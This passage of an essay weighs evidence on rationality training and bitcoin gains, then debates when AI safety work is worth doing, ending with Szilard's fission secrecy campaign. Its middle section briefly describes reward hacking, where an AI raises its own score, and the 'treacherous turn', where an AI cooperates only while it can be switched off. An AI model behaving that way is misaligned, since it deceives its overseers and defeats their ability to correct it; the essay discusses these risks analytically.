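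The larger study had no control group. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys (2015) surveyed people about a week before they attended a four-day CFAR workshop and again about a year later. Of the 196 who filled in the first survey, 135 filled in the second. Keys, who worked for CFAR, reported each change as an effect size, d, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the scores before the workshop. A d of 0.3 would take the average participant from the 50th to the 62nd percentile of the original group.

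| Outcome | Effect size (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Reasoning puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

Thirteen of the 24 outcomes improved significantly, when chance alone would produce about one. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but the workshop may not have caused the improvement. People may sign up for a workshop when they feel stuck, and then feel better a year later whatever they do. People who have spent four days at a workshop also have a motive to believe that it worked. Keys warned that participants might rate themselves higher on planning for obstacles just because the workshop had taught them that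 planning is good.

Keys had some evidence against other explanations for the improvement. People do not generally get happier or more emotionally stable during their twenties, and conscientiousness normally rises by about 0.03 standard deviations a year, far less than the 0.24 he found. If participants had been improving anyway, those who waited longest for the second survey should have improved most, but they had not. Dropouts did not seem to explain much of the improvement either. For the last two workshops, Keys followed up with participants until 88 per cent had replied, and the average improvement was the same as in the whole sample.

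The outcomes closest to "winning" barely changed. The income result is compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of roughly 0.15 standard deviations, and a year is a short time to find a better-paid job. The share of participants in a romantic relationship did rise, from 58 to 67 per cent, but this is hard to interpret without a control group.

Keys also tested reasoning directly. In one puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. Half the participants were given the puzzle before the workshop, and 34 per cent of them got it right. The other half were given it afterwards, and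 43 per cent got it right. With so few people, that difference could easily be chance. Tests of three other biases could not detect any improvement, because the participants didn't measurably show those biases to begin with.

Ten years later, people were still using these results to decide whether to attend. *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* compares the 0.36 gain in work satisfaction with the effect of antidepressants, about 0.3, and finds it impressive. But the two figures are not comparable, because the antidepressant figure is the improvement beyond that from a placebo, while CFAR's is the whole change over a year, including whatever would have happened anyway.

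The strongest evidence that people can learn to judge better comes from outside the community. IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, sponsored a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to make the most accurate forecasts of world events. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) reported in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that their group, the Good Judgment Project, improved accuracy by training people in probability, putting them in teams that shared information, and grouping the top 2 per cent of forecasters together. The training taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before and to average their estimates when they had several.

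A later analysis, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers et al., 2015), covered more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events over two years. It listed training among the main predictors of accuracy, along with intelligence, political knowledge, open-mindedness and teamwork. Each person made enough forecasts for the researchers to tell skill from luck, and skill was surprisingly stable over time.

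These results support the first step of the strategy more than they support rationality training as self-help. The forecasters, who were already smarter and better informed than most people, learned to predict elections and wars more accurately, which is very different from earning a higher salary. The training was also quite ordinary, so people could benefit from it without joining a movement or reading the Sequences.

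### The bitcoin test

Alexander thought that bitcoin had given the community the easiest test of winning it could ever have. In *A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy* (January 2018), he recalled that Wei Dai, one of the first people bitcoin's inventor contacted, often wrote on LessWrong, as did Hal Finney, who took part in one of the currency's first transactions. The forum first discussed bitcoin in early 2011, when one bitcoin cost 91 cents. The writer Gwern predicted that the price might someday pass $10,000, and quoted a blogger who advised buying a few but no more than ten.

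Ten bitcoins would have cost about $9 then, and they were worth $116,000 when Alexander wrote. The purchase made sense for anyone who thought the chance of such a rise was better than about one in 12,700. Most people in the discussion seemed to agree that the chance was better than that, but few bought any. Alexander looked up how to do it, found pages of technical instructions and gave up. In 2016 he told his father to invest in another cryptocurrency, Ethereum. His father did and multiplied his money by a hundred, while Alexander again bought nothing.

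In Alexander's survey, 9 per cent of all Slate Star Codex readers had made at least $1,000 from cryptocurrency by December 2017. Among those who had come from LessWrong, 15 per cent had done so, and 3 per cent had made more than $100,000. Alexander gave the community a C and himself an F. He concluded that its members had become much better at knowing what was true than at acting on it.

Falkovich looked at the same numbers and gave the community an A. Two thirds of the 1,289 people from LessWrong were under 30, and many were students without money to risk. Most had probably arrived too late for the early discussions, since the typical respondent to LessWrong's own surveys had been in the community for about two years. Some of those who bought lost everything when hackers robbed the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox. He doubted that even half had ever been in a position to profit, and estimated that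 at most 1 per cent of Americans had made $1,000.

Wider surveys suggest that LessWrong readers did do better than the public. *This Is What the Average Bitcoin Owner Looks Like* (Davies, 2018) reported that only 5 per cent of more than 5,700 American adults polled in January 2018 owned any bitcoin. *Deciphering Americans’ Views on Cryptocurrencies* (Liberty Street Economics, 2019) found about the same level of cryptocurrency ownership in a New York Fed survey of 1,146 people in May 2018. But both the owners and LessWrong's readers were mostly young men. A fair comparison would be with other young male programmers, and none of these surveys made it. Bitcoin's price was also near a peak in December 2017, so some of the gains may not have lasted.

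One commenter refused to regret not buying bitcoin, arguing that a rule that would have made him buy it would also have made him buy everything else that someone said could rise five-thousandfold. That is a good reason not to stake one's savings, but a weak excuse for not spending $9, since a person can afford many $9 mistakes. Holding bitcoin was probably harder than buying it. An investor who followed the standard advice to keep a fixed share of his savings in each asset would have kept selling bitcoin as it rose, and would have missed the gains that Alexander had in mind.

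### Mean and median

The argument about money resumed in June 2025, when one of LessWrong's administrators wrote on the site that he was baffled by complaints that rationalists weren't winning. He estimated that long-term rationalists earned on average 5 to 10 times as much as comparable people. He attributed most of the difference to a few huge successes, above all Anthropic, which he said accounted for about $100 billion in equity, "heavily concentrated in rationalists". He also credited early investments in cryptocurrency.

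The member who started the discussion had argued in a 2018 talk that rationalists were about as successful as one should expect. He replied that the software engineers he knew who read LessWrong did no better than those who didn't, and that Alexander's surveys showed ordinary American technology salaries. He also thought it silly to judge a group by an average that included extreme outliers. If Elon Musk has bipolar disorder, as some people believe, his fortune would bring the average wealth of Americans with that condition to $44,000 even if all the others had nothing.

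Both of them could be right about the figures. Suppose there are 1,000 rationalists and 1,000 similar people who all chose steady careers, with these invented incomes:

| | Steady careers | Rationalists |
|---|---|---|
| 995 people each earn | $150,000 | $130,000 |
| The other 5 each earn | $150,000 | $200 million |
| Median | $150,000 | $130,000 |
| Mean | $150,000 | about $1.13 million |

The rationalists' mean income is seven and a half times as high, but their median income is $20,000 lower. A survey would probably not reveal the difference in means, because if a random 100 of the rationalists answered, there would be a 59 per cent chance that none of the five rich ones was among them.

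The administrator accepted that the real pattern was similar. He thought rationalists' median income was a few tens of thousands of dollars lower than that of people who had stayed in stable software jobs, but their average income was many millions higher. He defended this as the right choice for people who want to solve the world's problems. He argued that nobody would judge the start-up investor Y Combinator by its median company, since a few enormous successes pay for all the failures. Another participant answered that a founder deciding whether to join Y Combinator would care a great deal about the median, because he has only one company.

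The disagreement is about whose gain to count. For someone who plans to give the money away, the tenth million does about as much good as the first, so the gamble in the table is worth its full average of $1.13 million. Most people value extra money less as they get richer. To someone who values every doubling of income equally, the gamble is worth only about as much as a guaranteed $135,000, so she should take the steady job. A movement can therefore become rich and influential through advice that leaves most of its members slightly poorer.

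The claim of 5 to 10 times is only an estimate. It mixes yearly income with equity, which is wealth and can lose its value. It also depends on the date and on which Anthropic shareholders count as rationalists. The biggest example in an earlier list of rationalists who had become rich was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022.

### Compared with whom?

Even an accurate figure for the community's income would not show that rationality training had raised it, because LessWrong attracted programmers and other clever people who would probably have earned good salaries anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz, whom defenders of the community sometimes mention as one of the world's best players of the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, entered the game's hall of fame in 2007, two years before LessWrong opened. In a footnote to *Extreme Rationality*, Alexander wrote that he knew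 of successful people who had become interested in x-rationality, but of nobody who had started out slightly above average and become successful because of it.

In *Practical Benefits of Rationality*, Dan Keys of CFAR used a LessWrong survey to measure how often people found new techniques that worked for them. People who had attended a workshop found one every 81 days, compared with every 154 days for everyone else. But the participants in Keys's own study were already finding one every 98 days before their workshop began, so most of the difference seems to come from the kind of person who signs up.

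Selection can also hide a benefit. A commenter on *No, Really, Why Aren't Rationalists Winning?* said that LessWrong, like most self-help communities, attracts "the walking wounded". Someone who climbs from well below average to slightly above it has gained a lot, but outsiders will see nothing remarkable. In Alexander's 2020 survey, readers' median life satisfaction was 8 out of 10, yet about a third of those who answered the relevant questions had, or thought they might have, depression and anxiety. These figures describe a blog's readers at one moment, so they cannot show whether reading it made anyone happier or sadder.

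Whether the training made someone more successful depends on how they would have done without it. In a reply to *Why Aren't Rationalists Winning (Again)*, a member called Viliam tried to imagine his life without the training. He thought he would still be clever, good with computers and probably well paid, and he might also be happy. But he would waste more time arguing about politics and would own no bitcoin. He put the chance that he would have joined a cult or lost his money in a pyramid scheme at perhaps 10 per cent. Falkovich credited LessWrong with large improvements in his finances, friendships and love life. Alexander thought that someone as intelligent and motivated as Falkovich would have found another philosophy of self-improvement and done just as well.

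Neither of them could check this. Doing so would require a larger version of CFAR's first experiment, with random admission and a follow-up long enough for careers to diverge. Keys had considered random admission for the 2015 study and decided against it, because CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to come and then keep them away for a year.

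## The argument for starting before the danger is visible

Yudkowsky did not need rationality training to make anyone rich. He needed it to produce people who could think about dangerous AI years before most experts saw a reason to. The case for such an early start has five premises, which different people supplied at different times:

1. Powerful AI will come, but clear warning of it may not.
2. People can do useful work on the dangers beforehand.
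3. Few people are doing that work, so each early entrant counts for more.
4. Reasoning about the subject is error-prone, so people must first learn to think well.
5. In a crisis, decision-makers turn to people who already have worked-out ideas and a reputation.

Alexander made a version of the argument in a May 2015 post called *No Time Like The Present For AI Safety Work*. He wrote that unless humanity destroyed itself first, it would eventually build AI as capable as people, then AI far more capable, and that human survival would then depend on that AI's goals. He was more than 95 per cent confident of each of these three steps. He was only about 50 per cent confident that useful research was already possible, and about as confident that people should therefore start at once. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps hold, the whole argument has a 21 to 25 per cent chance of being right.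 Alexander thought the stakes justified far more effort than anyone was making, and pointed out that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times as much for one fight as the world had ever spent on AI risk.

In *SSC Discussion*, a LessWrong thread on the post, one reader found a gap in the first step. Someone might think that humanity will almost certainly blow itself up, and that powerful AI has less than a 1 per cent chance of arriving before the year 3000. That person could agree with Alexander's conditional and still have no reason to worry about AI now. The argument therefore needs some estimate of when AI will arrive.

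### Smoke without an alarm

Yudkowsky thought that hardly anyone could predict when artificial general intelligence would arrive. He began *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10 per cent.

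Yudkowsky argued that people try to look calm while they check whether anyone else is worried, so everyone sees a room full of calm people. A fire alarm ends this, although it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door. Everyone who hears it knows the others have heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky argued that nothing would do the same for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle roughly the full range of mental tasks that people can. There might be warning signs, but people would always be able to dispute them. Even inventors misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. When AGI arrives also depends on what the best-informed team knows, while most experts judge by what they know themselves. And researchers at the frontier will always find their work hard, because they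 are paid to work on hard problems. He estimated that a graduate student could do in a week what the whole field could barely do five years earlier, so the difficulty of this year's work is a poor guide to how much time is left.

At one conference, a panel of well-known researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. One said unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other said scoring 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky concluded that the panel had not been using any model of future progress when it said that AGI was distant.

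He found the same problem in a survey of 352 researchers. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50 per cent chance of this happening within 121 years. Others were asked the same about every *task*, and they gave 44 years. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the first date should not be later than the second.

All this is good evidence against confidence that AGI is far away, but it is not evidence that AGI is near. Yudkowsky said that the best forecasters would probably have answered "could be tomorrow, could be decades" at both times. He also borrowed the computer scientist Stuart Russell's analogy that if astronomers saw an alien ship due to land in thirty years, people would start preparing today. But those people would know when the ship would land, whereas Yudkowsky thought nobody knew when AGI would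 arrive.

The past year has supported him on the unreliability of expert opinion, which reversed too quickly to be a good alarm. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalled setting out to explain why people were again expecting AGI to take longer, only for opinion to swing the other way as he finished. One of his examples was the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who in October 2025 had called AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, "slop" and talked of another decade. Within months, according to 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that publishes Wiblin's podcast, many experts were predicting an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

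### What anyone could do in 2015

Most of Alexander's commenters granted that dangerous AI would come but doubted that anyone could do much about it yet. If Alan Turing had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945, the comparison went, he might have told people to lock their punch cards in a box where German spies couldn't read them.

Alexander replied that the aim was to understand the broad kinds of problem a machine of 2075 would pose, not to write its code. He gave three examples. The first was wireheading. People with electrodes in certain parts of the brain will press a button thousands of times an hour to stimulate themselves, and lose interest in everything else. A machine that learns from rewards might likewise raise its own score directly instead of curing cancer, because that would be easier. The second was a form of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell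 makes it prudent to believe in God. If a machine chose by multiplying probabilities by payoffs, anyone could control it with a large enough threat, however implausible. The third was the evil genie problem, in which a machine told to end world hunger does so by killing everyone who is hungry.

Alexander said he would be extremely surprised if future AI used neither reward learning nor formal decision-making. He was right about rewards. Companies now train their leading models partly by reinforcement learning, the method he had in mind, and models that exploit loopholes in their reward are a practical problem. The wager is less relevant, since these models do not choose by working out explicit probabilities and payoffs. They also usually understand a plain request, though he had allowed that a clever machine might know what people meant without wanting to do it. So people working early could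 identify real problems, but they could not tell which would matter most for the systems that companies later built.

Alexander also had reasons for not waiting until there were better systems to test. One was what Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn". A machine told to cure cancer might cooperate with people while they could switch it off and stop once they couldn't, so tests on the weaker machine would be falsely reassuring. Alexander compared this to heroin, which animals never evolved a defence against in hundreds of millions of years because, until recently, none was clever enough to make it. Another reason was that the work might take too long to put off. A survey of AI researchers had put the median date for human-level AI at 2040, which left 25 years, and philosophers had already been arguing about Pascal's wager for 345 years.

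### When an hour of work is worth most

Even if early work does some good, later work might do more. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tried to set out what determines when work is most valuable. He started with what he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may discover that she chose the wrong risk, or the wrong part of it, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. If she had waited, she could have chosen her work better. Other things being equal, this makes an hour of work more valuable the later it comes.

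Four other effects favour working early. Changing course helps more the sooner one does it. Self-improvement, such as education or gaining political influence, brings benefits for longer if it comes first. Growth compounds, and Ord thought that an hour spent building a movement early might well produce a hundred hours of work later. Finally, some research requires a long series of stages, each of which must be finished before the next can begin. Ord called this serial depth and was least sure of it, since the examples he knew from business took a couple of years at most.

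He concluded that the coming decade should go mainly to growth, self-improvement and choosing a direction, and that most research on specific risks should wait for the decades after. He thought it quite plausible that doing such research immediately would be worth less than a tenth as much as doing it later, and that work on growth or direction would be worth ten times as much. If both figures are relative to later research, that work would be worth more than a hundred times as much as immediate research. In "Crunch time", the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom similarly prioritised analysing strategy and building up a base of capable people and supporters.

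Ord warned that a movement growing too fast might lose its values or collapse. He also accepted that some early research was worthwhile for its side effects. It could show whether a risk was credible, help with fundraising, and give the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers. The last of these is close to the early-credibility strategy.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a colleague of Bostrom's at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave a reason to do more research immediately. Many people will have a chance to prepare for AI that arrives in fifty years, but only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives soon. He assumed that nobody knew how hard the safety problem was, even to within a few powers of ten. If so, each doubling of the total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of success, and the benefit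 of one more unit of effort is inversely proportional to the total. Extra work therefore does the most good if AI arrives soon, because the total will be small.

He called the safety problem S if AI arrived within 20 years and L if it arrived 20 to 70 years away. The value of an extra unit of work on S, compared with one on L, was then

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S),

where p is the probability of facing that problem, n is how relevant today's work on it will turn out to be, and r is all the resources it will ever receive. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the institute for estimates. By their median answers, AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, work on the near problem was 1.5 times as well aimed, and the distant problem would receive ten times the resources. Multiplied together, these make work on the near problem about 3.3 times as valuable.

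A second model assumed that work attracts more work, so that a 1 per cent increase in everything done so far leads to a 1 per cent increase in everything ever done. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. The median estimate for the ratio of these amounts was 3, and 0.22 × 3 is about 0.66, so the model valued work on the distant problem about one and a half times as highly. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and was hesitant to take either at face value. His caution was reasonable, because the first model gives a result of 0.12 with the lowest estimates of all three ratios and about 150 with the highest.

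An example with invented numbers shows where the two analyses differ. Suppose a donor in 2015 has $1 million. There is a 20 per cent chance that AI comes soon, after others have spent $100 million on safety, and an 80 per cent chance that it comes in forty years, after they have spent $2 billion. If she invests her money, it will grow to $3 million in forty years, but she won't be able to use it if AI comes soon. Under Cotton-Barratt's assumption, the value of her money is proportional to the percentage it adds to total safety spending.

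| Illustrative choice | Added if AI comes soon | Added if AI comes later | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research now | 1% | 0.05% | 0.24% |
| Invest, then fund research | 0 | 0.15% | 0.12% |
| Recruit now, bringing in $10 million later | 0 | 0.5% | 0.40% |

Research now is worth twice as much as waiting if it is just as useful as later research. If nearsightedness makes it half as useful, research now and waiting are worth the same. If it is only a tenth as useful, which Ord thought plausible, waiting is worth five times as much. Recruiting beats both here, but only because there are forty years to use the recruits. If the chance of AI coming soon were 60 per cent instead of 20, research now would be worth 0.62 per cent and recruiting only 0.20 per cent.

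Ord based his advice on surveys suggesting that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. Many experts in 2026 expect it far sooner, so there may not be several decades left for the research he wanted to postpone. Cotton-Barratt's warning has held up better, since he counted anything up to 2035 as "soon". Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* later modeled the same question and also argued that funders should probably spend more right away.

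The number of people working on the problem grew. *Timeline of AI safety* lists an open letter, a conference in Puerto Rico and the founding of OpenAI in 2015, and Open Philanthropy's decision to make the subject a priority in 2016. The argument that each entrant counts for more when the field is small has therefore weakened as others have joined. It also held only on average. The first person to enter a field can make the easiest discoveries, but can just as easily spend years on a question that turns out not to matter.

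### The case for waiting

Robin Hanson, who had argued with Yudkowsky about AI since they shared a blog, thought most of this effort came far too early. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he gave two reasons to delay work on any problem: people will know more later, and resources saved now will buy more. He asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 founding an academic field to study nuclear war or social media addiction. He said a field is worth building only shortly before anyone needs it, and he thought human-level AI was at least a century away.

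Hanson accepted one exception, a scenario the community calls "foom", in which a small team's AI improves itself so fast that within hours to months it is more powerful than the rest of the world put together. Nobody would get much warning or a second chance, so anyone who expected foom would have to prepare early. Hanson thought it unlikely because innovation mostly consists of many small improvements. A field's few most cited papers receive only a small share of its citations, for example, and the speed of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. He saw no reason for progress in AI to depend much more on a few large advances.

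In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson (2022) expected that if AI improved gradually and many firms sold it, people would deal with problems as they appeared. He imagined a taxi company whose scheduling AI stops sending cars to waiting passengers. The company would soon notice and replace it. An AI running a whole firm or army could do more damage, but owners and governments already have ways to guard against coups by human managers. Liability insurance could cover harm to bystanders. Hanson did not mind a few people studying extreme scenarios, but he regretted that so many of those who took the distant future seriously had made one such scenario their default.

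A commenter on the LessWrong *Linkpost* to this essay complained that Hanson had given his own argument for safety without engaging with the arguments for danger. An earlier post, *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, had led to a more productive exchange, in which several people gave Hanson reasons to hurry that did not depend on foom.

One argument was that talent does not accumulate like savings. Keeping a researcher out of alignment today does not produce two researchers in twenty years. Money can grow, but if able people are scarce, a saved dollar will join a large pool that nobody can spend well. More people also cannot always make up for a late start. Fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein, and fifty Einsteins would not have discovered general relativity fifty times as fast. Hanson answered that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources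 devoted to it, and that alignment did not look like a problem that takes a set amount of time regardless of resources.

Another participant worried that AI might push people aside over years, and that using it would be too profitable for anyone to stop. People would then have plenty of warning but little power to act on it. This seems the best answer to Hanson, because it is consistent with his view of how technology develops and challenges only his confidence in the usual controls. Those controls are strong when the AI harms its owner, as in the taxi company example, but weaker when the owner profits and others are harmed.

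The same participant asked Hanson where he drew the line, since some people at DeepMind and OpenAI had already noticed a problem and begun to work on it. To that extent, the industry was doing what he had predicted. It is harder to say whether it would have done so without outside prompting.

Hanson has been right so far that progress would be fairly smooth. 80,000 Hours described AI as having improved "gradually but relentlessly" for years, and no small team has taken over the world. But he was badly wrong about speed. When someone quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's estimate of a 15 per cent chance that AI would make human labour obsolete within ten years, and 35 per cent within twenty, Hanson called the figures "crazy extreme" and said he would happily bet against them. Neither deadline has passed, but the figures no longer look extreme. Hanson had noticed the same kind of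 inconsistency in experts' answers as Yudkowsky had. He took it as a reason to trust his own longer estimate, though it was equally a reason to doubt any estimate.

His mistake about speed matters more to the argument than his being right about smoothness. By his own rule, a field is worth building if the time it takes to build roughly matches the time left until people need it. Founding one in the 2000s would have been absurd with a century to go, but it was reasonable with twenty or thirty years left.

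### Why begin with lessons in thinking?

Yudkowsky responded to this argument by writing the Sequences rather than by first hiring computer scientists. He wanted partly to find and train better researchers, but he also wanted an audience. In *Common Interest of Many Causes* he wrote that even a sympathetic bystander needs "a little more rationality than usual" to see the point of some causes, and he considered his own an extreme case. He thought that telling people a project was the best thing they could do hardly moved them, because the human brain can't grasp very large stakes. The X-Prize Foundation had done much better by telling rich people that its prizes were a cool thing they could do.

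His ambitions for the teaching went well beyond AI. In *Raising the Sanity Waterline*, posted on 12 March 2009, he compared religion to a canary killed by gas in a coal mine, since removing the canary does not remove the gas. He asked what one could teach people, without ever mentioning religion, that would raise their general standard of reasoning enough to deal with the underlying problem.

That autumn he applied the idea to catastrophes in a talk at the Singularity Summit, "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks". He warned the audience about the mistake his jazz example illustrates, finding a story more plausible because it has more details. The reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) thought the example ridiculous, because "plausible" does not mean "probable". That distinction is fair, but anyone planning for a technology that does not yet exist has little to go on except stories and must judge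 how probable they are. The warning applies equally to a detailed story about AI taking over the world and to a reassuring one.

People who knew CFAR could reasonably have thought its purpose was general. One member of the community later guessed that many of them, possibly most, would have said it was trying to raise the sanity waterline of the whole population. Yudkowsky had never hidden that teaching many people to reason was also a way to get some of them to work on AI, and after CFAR announced its focus on AI risk in 2016, another member remarked that this funnel had been there from the beginning.

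The panel that could not answer a simple question and the survey whose answers changed with its wording suggest that people reason badly about AI. It is much less certain that training corrects this. Short courses in probability made volunteers better at forecasting elections and wars, but those volunteers found out fairly soon whether they had been right. Someone thinking in 2009 about the AI of 2030 got no such feedback, and without it, training in rationality may make people more confident but no more accurate.

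If a course exists partly to find people who will work on AI risk, its graduates' worry about AI risk is weak evidence that the worry is justified. Hanson wanted to know what share of the people who thought the risk was large believed it for the same reasons. If a thousand people all learned the answer from the same essays, their agreement adds little to the evidence in those essays. It would count for much more if each of them had worked through the question separately.

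### Being heard in a crisis

The belief that decision-makers will turn to whoever has prepared is the least argued part of the case. Ord came closest to defending it. He pointed out that political influence, money and committed supporters are useful whatever the danger turns out to be, so they suffer less from nearsightedness than research does. Alexander made the more modest claim that nobody has to waste time during the "crunch period" on steps finished early. That could be true even if no official ever asked a rationalist for advice, since anyone can use a published result. Neither gave evidence of how governments or companies choose advisers in an emergency. The best place to look for that evidence is the history of earlier technologies.

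Hanson agreed that a few people should keep watch on any distant problem, ready to tell everyone else if they saw it coming. But he feared that a large, early campaign would damage the credibility of the warnings. If the public heard for decades about a danger that did not arrive, people would learn to dismiss the warnings as fear-mongering, and would still be dismissing them when they came true. Cotton-Barratt saw the same risk. If someone spends twenty years preparing for a 1 per cent chance that AI comes soon, then in most of the 99 per cent of cases where it doesn't, the effort will look like a waste of time and the original estimate will look foolishly high. He thought people could guard against this by not sounding too confident that AI was close. The wait has been much shorter than Hanson expected, which has limited the damage to credibility from warning early.

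Yudkowsky raises a more awkward objection to the strategy in his essay on fire alarms. Even if a few people could tell when AGI was near, he wrote, "nobody else knows to pay attention to you" rather than to the excited futurists or the sober sceptics. If a group with good judgement wants outsiders to listen, it has to give them something they can check, such as published work or a record of forecasts.

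Outsiders also have reason to suspect the motives of anyone who says their own field deserves more money. When Alexander published his post in 2015, one LessWrong reader summed it up as "I am stumping for my friends." Hanson argued that most researchers want more funding for their own areas, so everyone else needs a better reason to agree than the researchers' word. The person arguing with him replied that Christiano could earn more in other work and was paying for other people's alignment research out of his own pocket. But he admitted that he did not know what people should do if they lacked the knowledge to assess the arguments themselves, as most officials would in an AI crisis.

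## What happened when earlier small groups tried to shape a technology

Several small groups have tried to shape a technology before most people took it seriously. Their results are the closest thing to evidence about whether decision-makers listen to people who prepared early.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why such attempts are difficult. Nobody can predict the social effects of a technology early in its life. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him on this point: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the harm is obvious, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The later difficulty is also partly political. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, groups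 with an interest in keeping the technology form around it and obstruct control.

The early-credibility strategy is an attempt to escape the Collingridge dilemma by seeing the need for change while change is still easy. Collingridge trusted prediction less and preferred decisions that would be easy to correct.

In 2014 and 2015, Katja Grace, then a research assistant at MIRI, looked for precedents for work on AI safety. She started from the reasons Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell had given for finding such work unpromising. He had said that the danger was new, the prediction was complicated and few eminent scientists were worried. He had also said that people were acting fifteen years or more ahead with little feedback, and that much of their work would be useless if the danger never came. Grace wanted to know whether anyone had succeeded under such conditions.

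### Szilard and the secret of fission

The physicist Leo Szilard came closest. In 1933, after fleeing the Nazis for England, he began to wonder how to release the energy in atomic nuclei. If a neutron striking an atom knocked out two more, each of those could strike another atom, and the process would multiply. Szilard patented this chain reaction in 1934, eleven years before the first atomic bomb. He wanted the patent kept secret. The War Office turned him down, but the Admiralty agreed in 1936, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016).

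Hardly any physicists were interested. Nobody had yet discovered fission, the splitting of a nucleus, and Szilard planned to begin his search with iridium, which is far from uranium in the periodic table. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian said that people who thought Szilard was a crank in 1934 were perhaps right, given what anyone knew then. Some also suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* quotes Szilard's complaint that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". This is close to the dilemma that Collingridge described in his book some 45 years later.

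News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard, who was living there without a job or a home, asked the physicists at Columbia University to keep their fission work secret. Enrico Fermi, the most eminent of them, replied "Nuts!" Fermi doubted that a chain reaction would happen and thought scientists had a duty to publish, though he later agreed to abide by a majority vote.

The crucial number was how many neutrons each fission released, and only two groups were measuring it, one at Columbia and one in Paris under Frédéric Joliot. Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in friendly countries would exchange the manuscripts privately. By early April they had won over leading British physicists, a rival American group and the editor of the main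 American physics journal, and only the French had not joined.

The French refused to join the secrecy pact. Szilard had written to Joliot in February, but the letter was plainly personal and told him to expect a telegram, which did not come for weeks. Fermi wrote two days after Szilard and did not mention secrecy. When the proposal arrived, the French doubted that everyone would obey an unprecedented pact whose only known backers were two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. The French could lose credit and research money if others published first. An inaccurate news report also led them to believe that Americans had already announced the main result. Weart suggests that the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Niels Bohr had written to them about it.

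On 22 April Joliot's group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

A year later, secrecy worked. In spring 1940 Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague at Columbia persuaded him to keep it quiet. German scientists measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. That June Gregory Breit, a physicist who had often discussed secrecy with Szilard, used his place on a National Research Council committee to write to journal editors. Within weeks he and his colleagues were screening all American papers on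 fission, without government help. The German army was overrunning France at the time, and one eminent physicist told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier.

Grace's conclusions, as summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), are modest. Szilard probably slowed the German project, but it fell far behind the American one for other reasons as well. His most famous act, the 1939 letter to President Roosevelt that Einstein signed, led to a committee that does not seem to have caused the later rush to build a bomb. Wellerstein attributes that rush to a 1941 British report and to Vannevar Bush, an American science administrator with the power to act on it. He considers the secrecy campaign Szilard's most important contribution, because it began a system of review that its founders expected to be temporary but the government later took over.

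Szilard's five years of thinking helped him see at once what fission might mean, but did little to convince others. He persuaded them only after a discovery, a war and help from better-placed colleagues. Even inside the bomb project, where he was a prominent scientist, he never gained real standing with the state. A *Linkpost* about the scientists and statesmen of the period takes this as a warning that worried AI researchers will not necessarily decide how AI is used.

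### Asilomar

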